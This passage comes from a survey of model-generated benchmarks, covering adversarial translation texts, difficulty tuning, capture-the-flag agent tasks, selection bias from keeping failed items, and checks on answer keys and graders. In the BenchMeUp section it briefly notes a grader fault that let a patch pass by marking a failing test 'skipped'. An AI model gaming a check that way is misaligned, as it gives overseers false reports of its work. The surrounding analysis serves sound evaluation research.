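| None (original texts) | 85.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 92.0 |
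| Google Translate | 45.1 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 60.4 | 54.6 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1 | 65.8 | 58.9 | 66.2 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| All four at once | 53.3 | 59.4 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 76.5 |

Every set is harder than the original texts for every translator, which means much of the added difficulty is general. But Gemma 3 and the two Gemini models score within a point of each other on the original texts, while on the sets that target one of them, the targeted model scores lowest of the three, 7 to 12 points behind the next. A ranking of the three on one of these sets would therefore mostly reflect which model Gemini 2.5 Pro had targeted.

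Zouhar and colleagues warn against using the texts to compare models, because a set written against one translator favours others that don't share its weaknesses. They recommend using a set to find and fix faults in the translator it was written against, or attacking two models separately and comparing their worst cases.

Zouhar and colleagues suggest that attacking all four translators at once finds a more general kind of difficulty, since it also lowered o4-mini's scores, but this effect is clear only for one-shot texts. For those, selecting with all four translators lowered o4-mini's score from about 83 to 79. For the seedless texts, the joint set lowered o4-mini's score exactly as much as the single-target sets did on average.

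The target language matters in the same way. Seedless texts written to be hard to translate into German scored 59 in German, while those written for the other four languages scored between 71 and 75.

#### Human translators

If a text is hard because it is nearly meaningless, people should struggle with it too. Professional translators translated the texts written against Gemini 2.5 Flash into Czech and German, and professional annotators rated their work alongside Gemini's. The translators marked 28.5% of the seedless texts as untranslatable, against 4% of the one-shot texts, 1.5% of the seeded ones and 0.5% of the originals. The seedless figure was 53% for German but only 4% for Czech, so the translators probably had different ideas of what counts as untranslatable.

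The two rating methods give different results on the texts that people translated. Gemini scored 81 on the seedless texts and the human translators scored 89 when errors were counted and weighted by severity, with 100 being flawless. Both scored about 55 in the annotators' overall ratings, down from just under 70 on the originals. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the texts are about as hard for people as for machines, but only the overall ratings support this.

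MT-breaker doesn't check whether a text still makes sense. Xiong and colleagues check failed items before learning from them, and a similar check might have caught many of the untranslatable texts.

#### Hard texts without a target

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, take the target out of the loop. They use Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well translators will do. Since Sentinel is a neural network, its gradient shows which replacement of a word or word fragment would lower the predicted quality most. Their program keeps about 50 versions of a text, tries thousands of single replacements at each step and keeps those that minimise

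L = D + 20 × grammar penalty + 50 × distance from the other versions

where D is Sentinel's prediction. In the stronger of two variants, a second phase makes the text fluent again by choosing replacements that a language model finds more predictable.

This lowered the average score on xCOMET, an automatic 0-to-1 measure of translation quality, from 0.93 to 0.82 across 200 texts, five languages and three translators. Paraphrasing the texts lowered the average to 0.88, and asking a language model to swap two words lowered it to 0.86. Scores fell by similar amounts for all three translators (0.09 to 0.13), as one would hope when none of them was the target.

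The texts are often nonsense. In one, certain methods "will not mince to people who already have Type 1 diabetes". On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters gave the new texts 2.4 for grammaticality and 2.8 for plausibility, compared with 4.0 and 4.4 for the originals, although the new texts were as predictable to the language model as the originals. Raters' scores for the translations of 25 texts fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. The variant that swaps only whole words produces texts that read a little better, but it lowered xCOMET no further than the simple two-word swap did.

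### Tuning a template to a chosen score

An item separates the most models when about half of them fail it, so the aim is not always to make items as hard as possible. BeTaL, the method in *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025), takes a score chosen in advance, such as 50%, and searches for a kind of task on which the target model gets that score.

It starts from a template with adjustable settings. In the spatial reasoning task, particles move and turn on a square board, which can also move and turn, and the tested model has to work out where the particles end up. The settings include the width of the board (5 to 100 squares) and the number of moves of each kind (up to 15). A second template asks for the sequence of arithmetic operations that turns one number into another. The third adapts τ-bench, a test in which a model acts as an airline's customer service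 agent, with settings such as the number of passengers and bags. A program generates every item and computes the answer, so mistakes by the language model in the loop can't enter the answer key.

A designer model (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Grok 4) proposes settings, the program generates a small set of items, and the target, o4-mini, attempts them. The designer then receives a summary of the settings tried so far and the score that each produced. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings with the smallest gap

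g = |ρ̂ − ρ|

where ρ is the accuracy the builder wants and ρ̂ the accuracy the target achieved, and generates a larger set of new items from them. Dsouza and colleagues tried this for accuracies of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The average gaps on the new items, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial reasoning | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeTaL | 8.3–11.8 | 5.0–7.4 | 7.7–13.2 |
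| Random search that revisits good settings | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| Best of ten proposals, tried on the target | 11.7–21.4 | 29.8–31.1 | 10.0–20.8 |
| Best of ten proposals, chosen by a trained predictor | 22.2–33.1 | 31.2–33.8 | 9.7–20.2 |

The ranges cover the three designer models. Dsouza and colleagues describe BeTaL as two to four times better than the alternatives, but this depends on the alternative. Random search, which doesn't use a language model, had gaps only 1.1 to 1.7 times as large as BeTaL's in arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and 1.6 to 2.8 times as large in the airline task. With three repetitions per experiment, most of the confidence intervals overlap.

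Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable. The final airline sets have 50 items, so even perfect settings would miss the intended score by about five points on average. Luck also explains why the gaps looked smaller during the search. With GPT-5 as designer, the winning airline settings missed by 5.3 points in the search and by 13.2 points on new items.

The tests transferred fairly well to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same as o4-mini on the airline sets. On the other two tasks, their scores were further from the intended ones, but sets built to be harder were generally still harder for them. This makes sense because board width is a crude control, so it would be difficult for a designer to use it to exploit one model's quirks.

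The main limitation is that somebody has to build the template. Dsouza and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent the airline settings as well, and it added some sensible ones, such as how cooperative the customer is. But with these settings, BeTaL missed the intended scores on the easier sets by up to 24 points, compared with at most 16 points with the human-designed settings. The method also needs answers that a program can check, so it suits puzzles and database tasks better than history or translation.

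### Diagnosing how agents fail

A model working as an agent may take dozens of steps with various tools, and its final score doesn't show which step went wrong. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the generator a diagnosis of what went wrong. Its tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string.

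In the first round, eight models each wrote one task in each of six categories, using tasks from the Cybench benchmark as examples. Each model then attempted all 48 tasks three times. Every task is divided into four to six scored subtasks, from scouting the system to capturing the flag, which are worth ten points in total. The scores therefore show where an agent got stuck. The models also read the records of the attempts and labelled the cause of each failure, and GPT-5.6 Terra condensed their findings into feedback for the second round.

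In 14 of 33 failed attempts in the miscellaneous category, for instance, the agent committed to an unsupported guess about how the system worked, and in another ten it stopped exploring too early. The feedback also described the successful approach of comparing samples and deriving the rule from them. Accordingly, one of the new tasks requires an agent to work out a parcel's label from public samples before it can continue.

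Keeping such tasks valid takes a lot of work. Guo and colleagues ran each one to confirm that the environment started and that a stored solution got full marks. They dropped tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview solved completely. Human reviewers, helped by agents, then checked whether the rest were consistent and solvable. Guo and colleagues kept 66 of the 169 candidates for the two rounds.

To measure the effect of the feedback, they compared 18 second-round tasks with 18 first-round tasks by the same three writers, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5. The generation settings were otherwise the same. The mean score fell from 4.07 to 3.59 out of ten. The share of cases in which a model succeeded on all three attempts fell from 10.4% to 6.3%, a relative drop of 40% but a difference of only six cases (from 15 to 9 out of 144).

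All eight models scored lower in the second round, but they all took the same tasks, so this is much weaker evidence than eight independent results. If average scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two sets of 18 tasks has a standard error of about 0.67, which is more than the drop of 0.48. But Guo and colleagues had picked these three writers because their first-round tasks were the hardest. Some of that difficulty was probably luck that would not recur, so the feedback may have had a larger effect than the comparison shows.

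The choice of writers may also have affected the ranking. Across all 48 first-round tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 outscored GPT-5.6 Luna by 6.36 to 6.10. On the 18 that OpenAI models wrote, Luna led by 5.09 to 4.33, and it stayed ahead in the second round. Luna had written six of those 18 tasks. This might have helped it, or it might perform better on hard tasks.

*TRACE Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to role-play. It keeps each character's requirements and the scoring fixed, and uses failed conversations to guide how a simulated user questions the model. All 26 models scored lower on the new version, by 8.48 points on average. Since the requirements didn't change, better questioning evidently exposed lapses that the first version had missed. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of studying the failures from the effect of simply writing the questions a second time.

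### What feedback adds to instructions

In AutoBencher, the generator receives only a list of topics and accuracies as feedback, without any of the wrong answers. Li and colleagues removed this list and asked GPT-4 Turbo for important, difficult and varied topics, while still choosing the final topic by J. Difficulty fell from 0.440 to 0.257 in history, from 0.321 to 0.206 in economics and from 0.475 to 0.144 in science. The list had therefore raised the best model's error rate by 12 to 33 percentage points.

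Instructions alone fall short because models are poor at predicting how hard a task will be for another model, as the template experiments show. When Dsouza and colleagues asked GPT-5 for spatial reasoning settings in one attempt, without feedback, it missed the intended accuracy by 45 points on average, compared with 25 for random settings and 5 for GPT-5 with ten rounds of feedback. Claude Opus 4.1 did better without feedback. In arithmetic it missed by about 12 points with or without feedback, but in spatial reasoning feedback cut its error from 26 points to 7. This is a reason to be careful with benchmarks like EmergentTTS-Eval, whose generator had no feedback.

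For translation, the results also show how much of the added difficulty is specific to the target. Averaging over the four Google translators gives these losses in quality, in points, compared with the original texts:

| | Loss for the target | Loss for the other three |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, best of ten | 12.9 | 11.5 |
| MT-breaker, seeded | 14.0 | 8.2 |
| MT-breaker, seedless | 34.6 | 23.2 |

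One-shot generation uses the target only to pick the worst-translated of ten finished texts, and the chosen text is almost as hard for the other translators. When Gemini can read the target's translations, between a third and two-fifths of the difficulty is specific to the target. Seedless rewriting still doubled the loss for the other translators compared with one-shot generation, though people refused to translate many of its texts. Seeded texts were easier for the other translators than one-shot texts were, so their advantage is that they are varied and natural.

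Feedback may not explain all of these differences, because MT-breaker also revises its text ten times, while one-shot generation starts over on each try. Separating the effects of feedback and revision would require running the same ten revisions without showing Gemini the translations.

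## What choosing failed questions does to scores

Most of the loops described so far keep an item, topic or rewrite because some model did badly on it. This rule distorts scores even when nobody intends it to. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the distortion, and several studies make it possible to check that estimate.

### Defective items among the failures

Suppose 5% of the answer keys in a pool of 1,000 items are wrong. The target gets 90% of the correctly keyed items right. On the miskeyed items, the grader marks it wrong 95% of the time, often because its answer was right. On average, the target fails 95 of the 950 correctly keyed items and 47.5 of the 50 miskeyed ones, so a third of the items it fails have wrong answer keys.

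In general, if b is the share of defective items in the pool, w the probability that the target fails one of them, and a its accuracy on sound items, then

defective share of failures = bw / [bw + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

This share rises as the target improves, because a better model fails fewer sound items and about as many defective ones. With b = 5% and w = 95%:

| Target's accuracy on sound items | 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
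|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective share of its failures | 9% | 20% | 33% | 71% |

Requiring several models to fail raises the share of defective items further. If two models each answer 90% of the sound items correctly and share half of their failures, about half of the items that both fail are defective.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, offers the best check because its sample included questions that models solved. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys without knowing how any model had answered. The published counts imply that its objections stood for 55% to 61% of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, 13% of those on which the four leading models disagreed, and at most 10% of a random sample of 60 that every model solved. The first figure may be too high, because in 45 cases Claude's own answer was the one that most of the other models had given,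 and it may have made the same mistake. Removing every question with a standing objection raised all scores by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) covers only questions that an automatic grader rejected when GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered them. Reviewers then looked for errors in the questions themselves:

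| Benchmark | Questions | Failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | Faulty among the failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 (23%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 (35%) |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 (88%) |

UGPhysics has the fewest failures of the four and a very high share of faulty ones, as the formula would predict. Humanity's Last Exam has an even higher share, perhaps because its makers had already chosen questions that models failed. Selecting the questions that a strong model still fails applies the same filter a second time. Reviewers disagree about how many of the exam's questions are faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a wrong or unphysical reference answer in 16 of 99 physics questions (16%), while the table lists 86 of 202 as faulty (43%).

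Coding benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that required details missing from the task description. They didn't audit the other 362 problems, so we can't tell how much more common flaws are among the 138.

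The 95% in the example is too high for some kinds of defect. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one leading model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the failures. On GSM8K, a grade-school arithmetic test, and three others, the share of faulty questions was larger than the share that leading models failed, so graders must have marked models' answers correct on many faulty questions. (The paper gives the share of faulty questions in GSM8K as 5%, but its table shows that they removed or corrected 27 of the 300 sampled questions, which is 9%.)

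OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also supports this. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, yet the best pass rate is 80.3%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. Choosing failed questions would tend to remove these tasks, because the defect makes them too easy. If the target fails only 60% of defective items, their share of the failures in the first example falls from 33% to 24%.

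### The penalty on the target

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 sound items correctly, and the second model fails 10 of the 20 items that the first one fails. If a builder keeps only those 20 items, the first model scores 0% on the new test and the second scores 50%, although the two models are equally good.

Part of this gap closes when the first model tries again. If p is its probability of answering an item correctly, which varies from item to item, the filter keeps that item with probability 1 − p. The expected score on a fresh attempt is then

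E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

where E is the average over the original pool. If p were 0.8 for every item, all the failures would be bad luck and the new score would be 80%. If the model always got the same 80 items right and the same 20 wrong, the new score would be zero. In a more realistic case, it always gets 70 right, always gets 10 wrong and has an even chance on the other 20. It then fails about 20 items, 10 of them by bad luck, and on a second attempt it gets five of those right, for a score of 25%.

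An extreme result that owes something to luck tends to be followed by a less extreme one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues accepted an exact-answer question only if every model in their filter, which included GPT-4o and o1, got it wrong, so those models started at zero on such questions. Later runs gave low but non-zero accuracy. Phan and colleagues attributed this to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions.

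How much luck contributes to failures depends on the task. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 small open models answer 529 estimation questions hundreds of times each and measured the errors in powers of ten. For the typical model, 91% of the variation in error came from differences between questions and 9% from differences between attempts at the same question, so a second attempt at such questions would correct few failures. Grammar judgments are less stable. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, found that the best and worst scores from three runs on a language's 100 grammar items typically differed by 22 percentage points.

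Builders can reduce the penalty in several ways, but none removes it completely. They can sample the target repeatedly and keep only the items it fails every time. Five attempts remove almost all the even-chance items in the example, and the target's later score of about 3% reflects what it really can't do. But the test now consists of questions that this particular model consistently fails, so a rival with different weaknesses will still score higher.

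Another option is to rank only held-out models, meaning those that took no part in the selection. The comparison among them is fair as long as none is closely related to the target. Builders can also use several targets. If they keep the items that at least one of the two models fails, they get 30 items, and each model answers 10 of them correctly. The two models score the same again, as they should, but any model outside the pair may still have an advantage over both.

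#### Filtering with 18 different models

In an early test of the effect, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models in turn. The models were from the generation of BERT and RoBERTa, which needed training on each task. For every filtering model, the procedure was:

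1. Train the model on a small part of the task's training data, and record its internal representation of every item.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these representations, using random subsets of the training data.
3. Remove the evaluation items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeat until few are left to remove.

They then tested all 18 models, trained separately for this purpose, on the remaining questions. Scores fell in almost every case, and stronger filtering models produced harder sets. On MNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

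When the filtering model and the tested model had the same pretrained base, the tested model nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and it never rose. The two versions were trained on the task separately, so their shared weaknesses evidently came from pretraining, not from bad luck in a single run. The size of the falls is less informative, because the scores were within ten points of each other, so small changes could reorder them, and the rankings were unstable even for models unrelated to the filter.

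The filtered sets also contained more items on which human annotators had disagreed about the label, and this effect grew with stronger filters. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A concentration of defective items among the failures would produce this pattern, but so would truly difficult items.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty when people wrote the questions. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, annotators had tried to fool a version of RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which would spread the penalty across them but still favour items with low annotator agreement. They also advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model used to filter it. The penalty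 also affects newer models. On Zouhar and colleagues' translation texts, the targeted model scored lowest among comparable ones.

#### A panel of five targets

For the grammar part of M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues used the remedy of testing candidate questions on several models, and they measured how well it worked. Professional linguists wrote sentences with and without grammatical errors, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five panel models misjudged it. The panel excluded the flagship models so that the test wouldn't be fitted to the weaknesses of the models it was mainly meant to rank. Because the writers were paid only for sentences that fooled the panel, two other linguists checked each sentence, and about 17% failed the check. Burkert and colleagues then chose 100 of the remaining sentences for each language, mostly those that had fooled the most panel models.

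Models are scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgments, 0 for guessing and negative for judgments worse than guessing. The best model reached only 0.36, and two panel members were among the lowest scorers. Qwen 3-235B scored lowest, at −0.34, although neither it nor any related model was on the panel. The questions chosen with the two-of-five rule therefore evidently expose weaknesses that many models share.

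To see whether the selection harmed whole families, they set aside each panel model in turn and kept only the items that had fooled at least two of the other four. They then compared the change in its family's scores with the change for everyone else:

| Family | Panel model | Family's extra gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.069 |
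| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.068 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.022 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.014 |

The penalty clearly extends to other models from the same developer. Grok 4.1 Fast isn't on the leaderboard, so xAI's whole gain comes from later Grok models that weren't on the panel. OpenAI's models gained nothing, perhaps because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and most of the OpenAI models on the leaderboard are much newer. These figures may still miss part of the bias, because the check uses only the sentences in the final selection, and the panel member being checked had helped decide which sentences counted as hardest.

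Burkert and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 541 sentences that linguists had validated but that didn't make the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored −0.16 on the benchmark and 0.68 on these sentences, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 and 0.94. The gap between the two models halved, from 0.52 to 0.26, so selection affected the difference between them as well as their scores. Burkert and colleagues describe this set as free of adversarial selection, but they had restricted it to sentences that fooled at most one panel model, which selects for easy items. A random sample of valid sentences would probably give scores in between.

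### Wrong keys that reward their author

Suppose a model writes the answer keys and a share e of them is wrong. When this author takes the test, it repeats the mistake in a wrong key with probability r, and the grader marks it right. An equally able rival gives the same wrong answer with probability d. If the two do equally well on the correctly keyed items, the author's lead is

e(r − d)

With e = 0.1, r = 0.8 and d = 0.2, the lead is 6 percentage points. The lead cannot exceed e, so it is small when the key is accurate. It also shrinks if the author wrote the key with help that it lacks during the test, such as the Wikipedia articles in AutoBencher, because it is then less likely to repeat its mistakes.

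Different models' mistakes are related. If they weren't, d would be close to zero on questions with many possible answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared wrong answers on two large collections of multiple-choice results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On HELM, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random.

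These rates apply only when both models are wrong. To get d, we also need the chance that the rival is wrong on a question the author got wrong. If that chance is one half, d is about 0.3 for the first collection and 0.2 for the second, and the author's lead in the example is 5 to 6 points.

Other models from the author's company gain much less on average. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Under the same assumptions, that gives them an extra 0.1 to 0.3 points. Some pairs are much more alike, though. Two Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, and a model that similar to the author could gain almost as much as the author does. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even across companies, so d should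 rise as models improve. That would reduce the author's lead over other strong models, but both would still get credit for wrong answers.

In a further test, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for every question. A model's marked score then differs from its true accuracy by

(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the key's author is wrong)

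The answer key inflated the scores of models weaker than the one that wrote it, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger models. Suppose the key is wrong on 20% of the questions and a stronger model gets three-quarters of those right. The stronger model loses 15 points for its correct answers and can gain at most 5 by giving the same wrong answers as the key. This is a serious problem for benchmarks meant to last, because later models will probably surpass the one that wrote the key.

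Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' responses to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They ran 38 models five times on each item of ten benchmarks. They also compared the models' open-ended writing, using a measure based on how well one model's text helps to compress another's. Even the pairs that wrote most differently agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs scored 0.17. Part of this excess arises because the baseline treats the two models' failures as independent, even though hard questions are hard for all models.

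The estimation questions give a rough idea of the difference between r and d. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the sizes of the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Correlations between error sizes can't be used as values for r and d, but these also suggest that a model repeats its own mistakes much more reliably than other models do. Models from the same family were not detectably closer to each other than to the rest. Wrong answer keys could also create such correlations, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the items, and removing them changed the average error by about 5%.

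### When the biases offset each other

Suppose one model writes the keys and also serves as the target. Let e′ be the share of wrong keys among the items that the builder keeps, and let g be the author's deficit against an equally able rival on the sound ones. The author's net lead is

e′(r − d) − (1 − e′)g

and the biases cancel when this is zero. For a worked case, take 1,000 items with 100 wrong keys, r = 0.8 and d = 0.2, and an author that answers 90% of the sound items correctly. It fails 90 of the sound items and only 20 of the miskeyed ones, because on the other 80 it repeats its mistake and passes. Wrong keys therefore make up 18% of the kept items, and the biases cancel if the author trails by about 13 points on the sound ones. If it scores 20% on those at a second attempt and its rival 50%, it ends up about 14 points behind overall.

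The outcome is very different if the target is another model of the same ability. That model also fails 90 of the sound items, but it fails 80 of the miskeyed ones because it rarely makes the author's mistake. As a result, 47% of the kept items have wrong keys, and the author leads an equally able third model by 28 points, with nothing to offset the gain. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that the models' errors are otherwise independent and that nobody checks the keys. AutoBencher also had one model write the keys and used others as targets, but it selected whole topics and then wrote new questions about them, which should make the effect much weaker.

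Builders can't count on the two biases to cancel, because they depend on different things. Correcting the keys removes the author's gain but leaves the selection penalty. Sampling the target more often affects the penalty and the share of wrong keys differently. Builders also don't know e′ without an audit, or r and d without running the models again. Even if the biases cancelled exactly, they would do so only when comparing the author's score with one rival's. Other models would still lose points for correct answers wherever the key is wrong, and models related to the author might share its selection penalty but not much of its gain.

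## Checking that generated questions are valid

Selecting questions that models fail also selects broken questions, so anyone building a hard benchmark must also check for defects, and no single check finds them all.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the item again in a clean environment | Missing files, broken setups, results that don't repeat | A wrong question that runs perfectly |
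| Grade answers already known to be right or wrong | Graders that reject good answers or accept bad ones | Faults that none of the known answers triggers |
| Have a model solve the item without seeing the solution | Items that are too easy, and doubtful keys if someone reads the answers | Whether an unsolved item is hard or broken |
| Ask several models whether a failure is real | One judge's slips | Mistakes the judges share, including any in the key they all receive |
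| Have experts work through the item | Wrong keys, missing information, ambiguity | Facts that only the question's author knows |
| Compare the item with its seed | Difficulty from the wrong source | Wrong keys |

### Running the item again

The obvious way to check programming tasks is to run them. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that builds programming benchmarks from a written specification. A researcher might ask for real bugs in popular Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug. Claude Opus 5 turns this request into search rules, such as at least 100 GitHub stars for "popular", and finds candidates. A cheaper model, deepseek-v4-flash, then builds an item from each candidate. The bugs are real, but the models write the setup and the scripts that grade repairs.

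After the building agent finishes each stage, the system copies its files into a fresh container (an isolated environment with nothing left over from earlier work) and runs them there. The test must fail on the faulty program, pass on the repaired one and fail again once the repair is removed. The scripts must also accept the developers' own fix and reject an empty one.

The system built 198 items across four kinds of task, at an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each. In 108 of them (55%), something that had worked for the agent failed at first in the fresh container, and the agent had to fix it. The most common cause was that the item relied on files or software the agent had left behind.

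Bouzenia and Pradel gave the same specifications to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, running on the same cheap model. It delivered 200 items at $0.07 each. They then used scripts to check whether each item came from a real source, met the specification, could be built and gave the expected results. Only 10 of Codex's items passed, compared with 180 of BenchMeUp's 198. Each passing item therefore cost about $1.40 with Codex and $0.87 with BenchMeUp. The difference isn't due to replay alone, since BenchMeUp also had a stronger model to find candidates and a shared plan for building them.

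An item can run correctly and still be invalid. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 items by hand and judged three invalid. All three were among the ten they inspected for one task, in which a tool has to write a test that reproduces a reported bug. In two, the agent that built the item had written its own description of the problem instead of copying the original report. In the third, the reference test exercised code unrelated to the report.

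Six of the 40 had a faulty command for deciding whether a submission was correct. One fault let a patch cheat by marking the failing test as "skipped", which left no test to fail. Replay can't find such faults because it runs the checks that the agent wrote, and a wrong check gives the same wrong result every time.

Replay also discards good items. On three of the tasks, Bouzenia and Pradel had Opus 5 build items as well, at about $10 each, and it completed 40 candidates that the cheaper model had dropped. A benchmark built by a weak model will therefore over-represent bugs that are easy to set up.

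#### Replaying a recorded solution

Tasks on the open web don't come with tests to run. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, get round this by writing the question last. Their method, TRACE (no relation to the role-play test TRACE Bench), starts from a task in GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and writing code:

1. One agent studies the seed task and proposes ways to make it harder.
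2. A second agent follows the original solution, branches off along one of the proposals, and records every tool call and result.
3. The second agent writes a new question whose answer is wherever the recorded path ended.
4. A validator repeats each tool call, compares the result with the record, and reviews the logic of the whole solution.
5. Another model tries the question without seeing the record. If it solves the question reliably, TRACE rejects the question as too easy.

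In one example, the seed question asks for the name of Taylor Swift's debut album. The new question asks for the debut album of an actor who appeared in the video for a song on Swift's album and starred in a television series that began in 2003.

Writing the question last ensures that at least one path leads to the recorded answer, but the question may still have other answers, which repeating the path won't reveal. The review of the logic could reveal them, but the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, proposes the changes, writes the question and reviews it. If it misinterprets the wording when writing the question, it may well make the same mistake when reviewing it. Guo, Zhou and colleagues list the lack of a full human review among the method's limitations.

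The trial without the record removed a reported 42 tasks per round, and the published accuracies imply that 73 tasks remained in the first round and 69 in the second. A solver reaching the recorded answer without having seen it is the procedure's best evidence that the answer is right. TRACE rejects the tasks for which this evidence is strongest and doesn't require the solver to succeed even once on the rest. It would be safer to keep tasks that the solver gets right once or twice in ten attempts and have a person check those it never solves.

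### Testing the grader with known answers

A grader can reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones. A benchmark builder can measure both error rates by running the grader on enough answers already known to be right or wrong. Competitive programming has millions of such answers, because people submit solutions to contest sites, which mark them right or wrong.

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses submissions known to be correct or incorrect to improve the hidden tests for 11,682 programming problems. GPT-5 writes a program that generates test inputs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system runs the submissions on these tests and shows GPT-5 which correct ones failed and which incorrect ones passed. GPT-5 then revises its program, up to three times. For problems with several valid outputs, GPT-5 also writes a checker, because comparing text would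 mark some correct solutions wrong.

They compared the results with earlier sets of tests on about 11 million submissions:

| Tests | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+ (largest version) | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests-O, before feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O, one revision | 89.2% | 89.6% |
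| CodeContests-O, three revisions | 89.4% | 90.9% |

Nearly all the improvement in accepting correct solutions came from the first revision. The submissions used to measure this include the ones that guided the revisions, so some of the gain may not carry over to new solutions. Cai and colleagues got better evidence by training the same small model with each set of tests as its source of reward, then measuring it on LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark. The model scored 34.6% after training with CodeContests-O, 29.6% with the largest CodeContests+ and 26.5% with HardTests.

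HardTests shows how a bad grader can pass for a hard benchmark. Its makers aimed for tests that break faulty programs, but in this comparison it rejected almost a third of the correct solutions and caught no more incorrect ones than the largest CodeContests+. If a model's programs are truly correct a share c of the time, A is the rate at which the tests accept correct programs and B the rate at which they reject incorrect ones, then

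marked score = cA + (1 − c)(1 − B)

For a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives 73% on CodeContests-O and 57% on HardTests. HardTests looks 16 points harder, although the model and the problems are the same. It also separates models less well, because the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of A + B − 1. A true gap of 20 points becomes 16 on CodeContests-O and 11 on HardTests. (This assumes that the graders' error rates are the same for every model.)

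A newly generated question has no pool of past submissions, but a builder can write a few answers known to be right or wrong. In their manual inspection, Bouzenia and Pradel tried the developers' fixes, random patches and empty submissions. This finds crude faults in a grader but can't estimate its error rates, and it tests only the grader. If the question has a wrong answer key, the builder will also mislabel the answers used for the test.

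### Agreement among models

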